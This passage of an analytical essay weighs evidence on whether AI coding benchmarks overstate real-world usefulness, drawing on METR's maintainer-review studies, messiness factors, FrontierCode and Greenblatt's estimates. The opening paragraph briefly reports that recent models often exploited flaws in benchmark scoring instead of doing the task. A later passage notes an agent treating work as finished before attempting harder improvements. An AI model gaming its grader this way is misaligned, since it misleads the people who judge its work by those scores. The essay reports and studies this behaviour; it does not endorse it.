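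Kwa gave three reasons. In his own daily work, the gap between what models did on well-defined tasks and what they did in METR's codebase was growing. A four-month doubling time was also faster than progress in most other fields. And recent models often exploited flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, which suggested that they were learning some behaviour in training that was useless in realistic work. He expected the split to end when companies learned to apply reinforcement learning to realistic tasks, or when the method began to give diminishing returns, but he had no idea when either would happen. His argument implies slower growth for a time, then a lag that stays at whatever length it has reached. His two comments show that the question was unsettled even for someone who knew the data well, though they do not strictly contradict each other, because a benchmark of economically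 valuable work is still a benchmark.

Waldek Mastykarz reaches a similar conclusion in Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), starting from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Customers choose models by their benchmark scores, so companies train for similar tasks. SWE-bench's issues and fixes are also public, and more of them enter the training data with each generation of models. He thinks some of each gain is real and some comes from practice at one format. This too implies that usefulness grows more slowly than scores. But Mastykarz supports it with a drawing of two diverging lines and no measurements, so he explains how the gap could widen without showing that it does.

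Evidence can partly answer whether training on checkable tasks helps with other work. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game it has not disclosed, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code, models do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. These results show that skills carry over to unfamiliar material, but the answers in both cases are still easy to check. Epoch AI considers it less clear how far the skills extend to work that is harder to check.

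Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said on Epoch AI's podcast that coding agents seemed useful to him even on tasks unlike those in the benchmarks. He suspected that this was partly because companies train on many more kinds of task than outsiders see. If so, usefulness would lag behind the benchmarks by the time it takes to collect new training tasks, and the lag would stay constant if collecting them does not get harder.

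Kirgis (2026) goes further in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*. He believes that growth in AI's ability to affect the world has sped up dramatically, even if progress on certain benchmarks has not. That would mean real-world usefulness is gaining on those benchmarks. He cites changes in his own expectations about cyberattacks, jobs and automated research, which are harder to compare over time than scores. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical essay on LessWrong, warns against relying on such impressions, arguing that it is easy to make a model seem smarter than it is.

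The sceptics' most extreme example is chess. Ho takes it from Tamay Besiroglu, who applied a similar analysis to chess programs and found that they would have had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. Decades of further progress at chess did not make those programs useful for anything else, so their ceiling on other work was close to zero. Ho concedes that the conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative. Coding benchmarks also resemble programming far more than chess resembles office work. The example mainly shows that a steady trend on one kind of task does not by itself establish a trend on another.

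### Unused ability and slow adoption

People may also be getting less out of current models than they could. Much depends on scaffolding, the software that gives a model instructions and tools and divides up long jobs. Greenblatt expects fairly straightforward improvements in scaffolding to make models significantly more useful than they are in common use. When he tried to automate safety research, Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task, but he worked around this with better prompts and a program that coordinated several agents.

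Computer use may be another example. OSWorld found that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined, as METR notes. A better clicking tool could prevent many of those failures without any change in the model's reasoning. But METR doubts that inaccurate clicking explains the poor results on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's structure as text.

Recovering unused ability shortens the lag once. If better scaffolding halves the gap factor when the doubling time is 4 months, the lag falls by 4 months, then stays constant or grows as it would have anyway. Greenblatt does not think poor scaffolding is the main reason models do so much worse on METR's suite than on large, easy-to-verify programming tasks, and his own runs with different prompts and settings gave surprisingly similar results. But he thinks scaffolding will matter more for the next generation of models.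 If so, users could have more unused ability to recover each year, and the lag would grow unless their tools improved as quickly.

Habits take longer to change than software, and economists have described a similar delay with earlier general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains that such technologies require large complementary investments, many of them intangible, such as new ways of organising work. National accounts measure these investments poorly, so productivity growth looks lower than it is in the early years, when firms are making them, and higher than it is later, when they pay off. Correcting for this for computer hardware and software raises the estimated level of US total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

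A software team could go through the same J-curve. If it spends three months writing tests and instructions that AI agents can use, it ships less in those months and more afterwards. This implies that the benefits are delayed, and that the delay stays constant if teams take about as long to adapt to each new generation of models. However, the J-curve applies only to measures of output. It doesn't explain why a maintainer rejects a patch that passes the tests, because the maintainer is judging the patch and not how the team works.

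The evidence on habits is mixed. Ho cites a 2025 survey by Lockey and colleagues in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said AI tools were not helpful, required or used for their work. Only 14% said they did not understand how to use the tools, and 12% said they did not trust them. Ho calls this weak evidence, but it suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main obstacle. But a reader replying to *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* reported that AI was already doing 50–80% of what new hires used to do in their field, and that colleagues were "scrambling" to reorganise their work around it.

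### Missing context

Ho attributes much of the gap to what benchmark tasks leave out, and uses email as an example. Models can write a plausible email faster than any person, and few emails take anyone an hour, yet people still write their own. Ho went through emails he had received over the past year and asked why AI had not handled them. An AI needs the details of a conversation about a project to follow up on it, and information about what its user wants to answer a message about a possible job. Some of this information is easy to supply, for example by giving the AI access to a calendar. The rest might require people to record their conversations routinely, which would raise privacy and security problems and violate current social norms.

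Programmers face a version of this problem too. Microsoft's list of what SWE-bench leaves out includes in-house software the model has never seen and a team's own conventions. MirrorCode, at the other extreme, gives the AI the documentation and a working copy of the program it must imitate, and the AI can run that copy any number of times to see the right output.

A more capable model still lacks information about decisions that nobody wrote down. This limits its usefulness for work that depends on those decisions until someone gives it access to the information. If organisations do this gradually, the effect across the economy would look like a long delay. But in Ruthenis's thought experiment, the model receives everything on the engineer's workstation and still falls short, so his prediction must rest on models using the information poorly or lacking some other ability.

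Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, suspects that the gap is built into benchmarking. He gave the example of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science that people cannot pass just by searching the web. On Epoch AI's podcast, he said that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer its questions to affect the economy far more than models did when they reached 50%. He thinks researchers keep designing benchmarks to capture some broad ability, only to find that AI does very well on them and the usefulness "isn't quite there". It may be inherently hard to fit the complexity of long real-world tasks into anything a benchmark can score.

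Burnham answered that people infer more from benchmarks than the tasks justify. He discussed GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, which models had nearly saturated without a matching effect on productivity statistics. In each task, the model is given the documents it needs and has to produce another document. A high score therefore shows that people can delegate self-contained tasks, and Burnham found that AI had become much better at those over the previous year. He also thought the economy would have taken a while to find all the uses for GPT-4 even if progress had stopped there.

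Burnham's last point implies a delay. Adamczewski's view fits either model, because he says that usefulness has fallen short of each successive benchmark but doesn't say that the shortfall is growing. If every new benchmark overstates usefulness by about the same factor, the lag is constant.

### When checking costs more than doing

People inside the industry have worried about reliability for years. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes an older interview in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was asked what the most likely reason would be if language models turned out to have disappointing economic value. He thought disappointment unlikely but named reliability, because the systems are worth much less if people still have to double-check everything.

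The uplift formula implies that AI saves time only when its success rate is higher than the fraction of the job's length spent on describing and checking. If these take 35 minutes of a one-hour job, the AI has to succeed more than 58% of the time. If checking takes a fixed fraction of the job's length, the required success rate is the same for long and short jobs, so the lag stays constant. If longer jobs take disproportionately long to check, the required rate rises as developers hand over bigger jobs, and real-world usefulness grows more slowly than the benchmark. Once checking takes as long as doing the work, even a perfect AI saves no time if someone has to check its output.

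Ho notes that many real tasks require success rates of 95% or more. As in the earlier example of a job that needs 98%, this implies a lag that could be years long but stays constant as long as the slope of METR's curve does. It would be fairer to compare AI with people, who also fail. METR's human testers succeeded on only about half of the one-hour tasks. Ho doubts that this weakens his argument much, because many testers failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded quick guesses and giving up early.

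A better reply is that some kinds of work are getting easier to check. Greenblatt explains that on easy-to-verify tasks, the AI can write tests and revise its solution until it passes. It can recover from its own mistakes, so nobody has to inspect every step. This helps least where only a person can tell whether the result is good. In *All of Thomas Kwa's Comments + Replies*, Kwa also asks what AI needs to speed up a software project when humans write better code than it does, and says it depends on how people use it.

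High standards can also hide progress. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher counts a task as complete only if the result is good enough to use in practice. Under such a rule, an AI can improve for a long time before anyone benefits. For example, if a developer accepts a change only when it meets eight requirements, such as handling errors and following the project's conventions, and the AI meets each one independently with the same probability, the chance of acceptance is that probability raised to the eighth power.

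| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that the developer accepts the change |
|---|---|
| 70% | 6% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

Going from 70% to 80% on each requirement adds 11 points to the acceptance rate, and going from 80% to 90% adds 26. In a study that ended at 80%, the AI would still look nearly useless, just before the largest gains. This supports a delay rather than a permanent gap, provided that the AI improves on all eight requirements. If it stays at 50% on one of them, the developer will never accept more than half of its changes, however well it does on the others, and the gap will persist.

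### Taste and judgement

Greenblatt suggests that the requirement that improves most slowly may be taste and judgement, meaning good instincts and good calls in cases that are not straightforward. In the Redwood Research post, he describes AI as quite bad at this in many fields and as improving "substantially slower" at it than at general agentic work (long tasks that an AI carries out by itself with tools). In software, he finds that poor taste is often the main obstacle when a task is not fully specified. It seems to be a major limit on code quality even when the specification is complete.

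He offers one possible explanation. A model gets its taste mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text, or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field. Taste does not carry over well between fields. So where companies have not done much reinforcement learning, taste improves only as fast as pretraining does, which he estimates is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall.

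If the benchmark horizon doubles every 4 months and taste alone limits real work, this argument implies that the real-work horizon doubles every 8 to 12 months and the lag grows by 6 to 8 months a year. That is an upper estimate, since taste does not limit every job. The argument also depends heavily on the two-to-three-times figure, which is Greenblatt's rough guess.

He ran into this problem in his own projects. With his coordinating program, AI completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two very large software projects, but the code quality was low. The AI set poor priorities and tended to treat the work as finished before trying the harder improvements, and he had to remind it to clean up its code. On a research task to improve something already well optimised, it made as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to just over a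 week. The main obstacle in that task was finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. He adds that some of what looks like bad judgement may come from flawed incentives in training.

People can partly make up for an AI's poor taste. Greenblatt got better results by having the AI work far more thoroughly than a person would, even though much of the extra work had little value. He also expects that 15 minutes of human advice every day or so would help a lot, because many of the AI's mistakes are obvious to someone who barely knows the project. Much current progress in AI research comes from fairly unoriginal work, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would still speed it up a great deal. But if an AI excelled only at the checkable parts of research, the other parts would soon limit a company's progress.

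The trend could also change under Greenblatt's explanation. If taste depends on pretraining, faster progress in pretraining should improve it, and in April 2026 he thought pretraining might advance especially fast that year.

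## The same code judged by tests and by maintainers

If AI improves more slowly at taste than at correctness, maintainers' opinion of its code should improve more slowly than its test scores. The most direct way to check this is to test the same code that maintainers review, so that only the standard differs. METR has done this twice, with one model in August 2025 and five in March 2026.

### Eighteen issues and one model

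For the first study, METR took 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 of them from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library. The issues came from the experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down, so METR knew how long a maintainer had spent on each one. The times ran from 20 minutes to four hours and averaged 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the tests the human author had written.

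The agent's code passed all of those tests in 38% of runs (±19 points). METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 issues and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Of the four attempts that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and one had a functional fault that the human author's tests had missed.

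In one of these issues, the agent had to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. Its function did the same thing as the human version, but the agent wrote its own code for counting characters when the library already had a function for that, and it added unnecessary type checks. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to bring the change up to standard.

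The estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes over all 15 attempts and 26 minutes over the four that passed the tests. A maintainer needed about 78 minutes to resolve an average issue by hand, so the agent's code can still be useful despite a merge rate of zero. If repair takes 42 minutes, the agent saves time when describing the issue and reading the result take less than 36 minutes in total. However, METR calls its repair times very rough, and its own researchers estimated them, not the projects' maintainers.

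Four test-passing attempts are also too few to estimate an acceptance rate reliably. If maintainers would accept 40% of such changes, they would still reject all four 13% of the time. The study covered only one model, so it could not test for a constant lag, but METR raised the possibility. The agent had made decent though incomplete progress on documentation, tests and style, so these might be improving about as fast as the core code while lagging behind it.

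### Five models and four maintainers

The second study was large enough to look for a trend. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The changes came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

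In the main analysis, maintainers reviewed 265 changes, all of which had passed the tests. The number per model ranged from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, and used the 31 changes outside the main analysis to check that assumption.

The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They either accepted the change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. Because each maintainer reviewed several models' changes for the same issue, METR checked whether they became stricter or more lenient over time and found no sign of either.

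Maintainers also disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. They rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they didn't think the rejected ones were bad.

METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. A model whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%, because maintainers accept its changes half as often as the human ones. METR did not adjust the test scores, because every human change passes the tests.

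### A clear gap and an unclear trend

On the adjusted scale, test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than merge rates, with a standard error of 2.7. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. When METR used a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, scores were still about half the test scores.

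The standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap's size because METR treated the 68% as exact. With 47 human changes, a 95% interval for that figure runs from roughly 55% to 81%. Recalculating the average gap at those two ends gives about 16 and 30 points, so a gap remains across the interval.

The trend matters more for distinguishing a constant lag from a persistent gap, but the evidence on it is much weaker. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), a difference that is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. The result also depends heavily on which models and projects are included, as the table shows (standard errors in brackets).

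| Analysis | Test score minus merge rate, in points | How much faster test scores rise, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

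"Leading models" are those that had the best SWE-bench Verified score at release, which in this sample is every model except GPT-5. Excluding GPT-5 cuts the difference in growth by more than half and doubles its standard error. On scikit-learn, merge rates instead rose faster than test scores. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so an apparent difference between those projects could come from the two reviewers' different standards.

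Most of the difference between the unadjusted and adjusted figures comes from the arithmetic of the adjustment, although the unadjusted ones look like firmer evidence of slower growth because 15.5 is more than three times its standard error. Dividing by 68% multiplies every merge rate, and its yearly growth, by about 1.5. Together, the two versions imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year, and merge rates by about 12 before the adjustment and 18 after it.

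Which version is right depends on why maintainers rejected 32% of the human changes. If they reject good code that often whoever wrote it, the adjusted figures are the fair ones. If they accepted some of the human changes because they recognised code that had been in their projects for years, then 68% is too high and the adjusted gap should be even smaller. In either version, a widening gap in percentage points is compatible with a constant lag at this stage of the curve.

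### Why maintainers said no

Maintainers gave other reasons besides code quality. Some changes broke something elsewhere in the project, and others didn't properly fix the issue even though they had passed the tests. The argument about taste fits only the complaints about code quality. The other two problems are failures of correctness that better tests could catch.

The mix of reasons changed from model to model:

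- Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in changes that had passed the tests.
- Claude Opus 4 got hardly more accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, many issues on which the older model had failed the tests were now failing only on code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

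The Opus 4 result shows how a merge rate can hide progress. Code that fails the tests and code that needs tidying up both count as rejections, but a developer would much rather receive the second. The earlier example of a change that has to meet eight requirements illustrates the same problem.

Sonnet 4.5's largest gain over its predecessor was in quality, which counts against the idea that quality is stuck. But one step between two models from the same company is little evidence of how fast quality is improving. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the Claude models of its time (61 changes, against 60 for Opus 4 and 63 for Sonnet 4.5), but models with such similar benchmark scores can still differ a good deal in how acceptable their code is. A trend line through five models from two companies mixes that difference with progress over time.

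### Reading the lag from the horizons

METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, using the estimates of task length that come with SWE-bench Verified. The gap between them can then be read as a lag in calendar time. The last two columns below are calculated from METR's rounded figures and do not appear in its study.

| Model | Release | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Gap factor | Lag |
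|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 | no earlier model to compare |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 | 6.6 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 | 11.0 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 | more than 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 | 12.5 months |

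Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, has a horizon of 8 minutes by maintainers' standards. The horizon by tests rose from 4 minutes in June 2024 to 31 minutes in February 2025, almost three doublings in about eight months. If it doubled at a steady rate, it reached 8 minutes by mid-September 2024, which gives Sonnet 4.5 a lag of about twelve and a half months. GPT-5's horizon by maintainers' standards is 2 minutes, lower than any horizon by tests in this sample, so the data give only a lower limit for its lag.

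The estimated lag nearly doubled in seven months, as the persistent-gap model predicts, but the data are far too noisy to show that it really grew. If Sonnet 4.5's true horizon by maintainers' standards were 4 minutes, its lag would be 15 months, and if it were 16 minutes, the lag would be just under 10 months. Every figure in the last column also depends on the same eight-month period, for which METR has a model at each end and none in between. If the horizon measured by tests jumped late in that period instead of growing steadily, all the lags except Opus 4's and GPT-5's would be shorter.

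One of the steps is also impossible under any of the models of the gap. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, the lag grows by about four and a half months, although they were released less than three months apart. The lag can grow by more than the time between releases only if the real-work horizon shrinks, and here it falls from 6 minutes to 4. Yet METR found that maintainers accepted slightly more of Opus 4's changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so the drop probably comes from fitting a curve to few data points, not from worse code.

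Most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so the fit is weak and METR had to extrapolate to find the 50% point. It regards only the large difference in level as robust. Its best estimate is that the horizon's doubling time is 9.8 months shorter by tests than by maintainers' decisions, but it calls the interval around that figure "hard to take seriously". Straight lines through the rounded values give doubling times of about 4 months by tests and 14 months by maintainers' decisions. Leaving out GPT-5 cuts the second figure to about 8 months.

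Much of the apparent difference in growth also comes from a single step. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon measured by tests grew almost eightfold, while the horizon measured by maintainers grew threefold. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, the test horizon grew by a factor of 1.6 and the maintainer horizon by 1.3, from 6 to 8 minutes. Because those minutes are rounded, the maintainer factor could be as high as 1.5.

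After that, however, the two models' predictions diverge. If the lag stays at twelve and a half months, the time horizon as judged by maintainers should repeat the rapid rise of late 2024 and reach 31 minutes by about March 2026. If the horizon instead keeps doubling every 14 months, it should be only 10 or 11 minutes by then. Repeating METR's study with AI models from spring 2026 could help distinguish between these predictions, because a threefold difference is easier to detect than any difference in the existing data. The study would need longer tasks to do this well.

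### Did merge rates improve at all?

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* re-analysed METR's merge rates and reached a more pessimistic conclusion than METR. It compared three descriptions of the data: a gently rising line, a single step up around the end of 2024, and no change at all. To test each description, it left out one model at a time, fitted the description to the other four, and measured the error in its prediction for the one left out.

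The flat line had the lowest mean squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line. Entropic Thoughts concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. If that were right, their programming ability would have a very low ceiling.

These numbers don't support that conclusion. Their square roots give typical errors of 10.0, 10.8 and 11.4 percentage points, so the best and worst descriptions differ by less than 1.5 points, while the sampling error in each model's merge rate is about 4 to 6 points. The method also favours simple descriptions when there are so few data. Leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, means extrapolating the rising line eight months back from four models released within seven months of each other. With only five models, a flat line can easily have the smallest error even when the true trend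 is a moderate rise.

The re-analysis does show that METR's merge data provide no firm evidence of improvement during 2025, which is a fair warning against reading steady progress into them, even at a slower rate. The post also acknowledges that people were reporting a new jump in ability, and that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for any model after Sonnet 4.5.

### What a single review leaves out

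Each AI had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise a change after reading the maintainer's comments. An agent could do the same, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code. It thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems with quality and project conventions. If so, part of the measured gap could close without any improvement in the models themselves.

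The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks a project runs on every proposed change. They couldn't run the tests or the style checker, and METR told them only that the code had passed a set of tests. In a real project, an agent could have used the output of those checks to clean up its code before anyone reviewed it.

Other choices favoured the AI. METR asked the maintainers to disregard missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any, and it removed leftover debugging files by hand. In the 2025 study, every change that passed the human author's tests lacked adequate tests of its own. Merge rates would probably have been lower if the maintainers had applied their usual rules.

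The changes were also small, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. Changes this small raise fewer design questions, so the results may understate the gap for larger changes. They also cannot show whether the gap grows with task length.

METR's assumption that maintainers would reject everything the tests reject could make the gap look too large. METR checked 31 failed changes covering 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one issue, and correcting for that made little difference. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) gives more reason for concern. It looks for tests in SWE-bench Verified that would reject a reasonable, correct fix, loosens them and regrades patches that had failed. A large share then passed. Not all of those patches are good, since looser tests let more patches through whether or not the original tests were unfair,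 but METR's 27 issues were probably too few to show whether its assumption makes much difference.

A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that code works either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' attempts to make software run faster. Of 30 changes that maintainers had merged, nine either gave no significant speedup on the main workload or slowed it down. Nearly half of the 30 altered the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover. Although maintainers catch problems that tests miss, they also overlook some that measurement would reveal, so a rising merge rate could partly reflect code that merely looks more convincing.

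### Newer models and stricter graders

The last model METR tested came out in September 2025, just before many programmers noticed a change. *November Inflection* (2026) calls the release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November, together with Anthropic's Claude Code tool, a key moment. It quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought the models had improved only incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which many harder problems became solvable. This is an impression, though, and Entropic Thoughts points out that people said much the same throughout 2025, when the merge data showed no clear rise.

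The closest thing to a merge study of 2026 models comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, had more than 20 open-source maintainers build 150 tasks from 36 projects, with over 40 hours of work on each. The maintainers listed what they would require before merging a solution. A solution scores zero if it misses any of these requirements, and otherwise earns points for further qualities such as readability.

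One task shows what such a grader can catch. The AI has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, the first line of each long warning will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made using the function for all warning output a condition for merging.

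In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on those 50. Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. In the first revision, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it began giving zero to runs where the AI had looked up a solution on the internet. The second, in October, introduced larger tasks and 43% more conditions for merging. Comparing scores across versions would therefore mix progress with changes in the rules.

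Below are some of the figures from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), comparing how the same models perform under the two sets of rules.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

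The five models score within about 10 points of each other on the older version but are spread over 28 points on the newer one, where the scores of the two strongest fell least. As with GPT-5 in METR's sample, models that score similarly under an easier standard can score very differently under a harder one. The size of the gap in any given month therefore depends a good deal on which company's model the researchers pick, so a study of the trend should follow one company's models or always use the best available.

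FrontierCode still can't replace a repeat of METR's study. Programs and language models grade the code by the maintainers' written rules, and no maintainer reads the AI's code. FrontierCode's scores combine correctness and quality, so they don't show how many correct solutions fail on quality alone. Cognition also sells a coding agent, and its claim that the benchmark misjudges far fewer solutions than an older one rests on its own analysis. Once a machine can check maintainers' requirements, AI companies can train on similar ones, so Goodhart's law applies here too.

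*SWE-Gate* (2026) is better suited to the question. Its 303 repair tasks from 75 projects come with two separate sets of tests, one for whether the code works and one for additional constraints that reviewers had set. As in METR's study, each model gets two scores on the same code, but new evaluations don't require recruiting maintainers. The first evaluation covers four language models in the same agent software. Testing older models as well would show whether the second score follows the first after a fixed delay, at least for constraints that a program can check.

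## Tidy, messy and harder tasks compared across model generations

In maintainers' reviews, the code stays the same but the grader changes. Researchers can also keep an automated grader and change the tasks, which costs less and makes it easier to cover many generations of models.

### METR's sixteen messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues compared tidier and messier tasks within the set used for METR's time horizons. They listed 16 features common in real work that they expected to make tasks harder for AI. For example, an early mistake may permanently lower the score, the situation may change while the AI does nothing, or the AI may have no easy way to check its answer before submitting it. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each task had, excluding tasks that take people under a minute. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has.

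METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so even METR's messiest tasks are tidier.

Among tasks of similar length, each additional messy feature went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. The agents' transcripts suggest some reasons. Without tests to run, agents often couldn't tell whether their solution was right. They also rarely looked for information before they needed it. In one task, they knew where to find the documentation for an unfamiliar interface, but they typically guessed at commands and read the documentation only after an error.

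But AI improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half of the set. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in the messier half.

If two success rates rise at the same steady pace, one follows the other after a constant lag. A rise of 40 points in 28 months is about 1.4 points a month, so one additional feature lowers the success rate by roughly as much as six months of progress raises it. At that rate, a research paper, with 6 to 12 more features than METR's average task, would be about three to five and a half years behind. This estimate extends a straight line far beyond the data and is not a forecast.

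The comparison covers models from GPT-4 to o3 and o4-mini. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored zero on the messier half. METR does not appear to have published a repeat with newer models, so the finding predates Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Messier tasks tend to be longer. Very few short tasks have a high messiness score, so the comparison of tasks under an hour is mostly between tidy tasks and slightly less tidy ones.

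Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose the messiness features partly because models at the time struggled with them. That choice would make the newest models in the sample look worse on messy tasks, so it can't explain why performance on the messier half improved as fast as performance on the less messy half. But the features may describe the weaknesses of later models less well.

A change that makes a task messier and slower for people may not make it harder for an AI, though the evidence here is a single METR task. In that task, the AI has to find a fact in a collection of research files. METR gave the files meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question called the document the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing and guessed.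 Without the name, it searched more broadly.

### A low success rate and a steady trend

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay for Transformer, Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He argues that METR should have made this its main result, since those tasks are more realistic.

His figure is good evidence that AI was unreliable on messy tasks in early 2025. Some of the low success rate is due to task length, because the messier half contains more long tasks. The figure doesn't show whether the messier half was falling behind. METR's finding of similar gains is the relevant evidence for that.

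Long-range forecasts depend more on the trend than on the current horizon. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, o1's horizon of 39 minutes doubles every 218 days, so AI reaches a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon is half as long, AI reaches that point 0.6 years later than forecast. If the true doubling time is twice as long, AI reaches it 4.8 years later than forecast.

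Witkin disputes the trend as well. He thinks METR's human times may be too long by different factors at different task lengths. Specialists might finish long tasks much faster than METR's testers did, but short tasks only a little faster. If a specialist needs 30 minutes for METR's one-hour tasks and two hours for its eight-hour tasks, a rise in the horizon from one hour to eight is two doublings instead of three, and a doubling time of 4 months becomes 6.

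The little evidence available suggests the opposite. In METR's comparison of maintainers and outside contractors, three issues that took a maintainer 5 minutes took contractors 69 to 93 minutes, and one that took a maintainer 20 minutes took a contractor 113. The contractors' times were proportionally most inflated on the shortest jobs, so the horizon would grow faster if it were measured in maintainers' time. Four issues are too few to settle the matter, but Witkin cites the same comparison to show that METR's times are too long, and he offers no measurements showing that long tasks would shrink more.

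METR's suite has so few tasks that the mix of tidy and messy ones at each length also affects the benchmark horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction.

### Greenblatt's estimates for easy and hard-to-check work

METR's messiness score gives equal weight to all 16 features. Greenblatt, in his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, thinks the ease of checking the result is especially important. On an easy-to-verify task, the AI can test its own work as it goes. On some other tasks, the AI company can check the answer during training, but the AI can't easily check it while working. Greenblatt thinks AI performance drops much more between these two kinds of task than between the second kind and tasks that even the company finds hard to check.

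He estimates how much horizons on two other kinds of work differ from those on METR's suite. The last column converts his estimates into time, assuming that horizons double every 4 months.

| Kind of work | Horizon compared with METR's suite | Difference in time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-verify software tasks that need few new ideas | About 20 times longer | About 17 months ahead |
| Randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies | 2 to 3 times shorter | 4 to 6 months behind |

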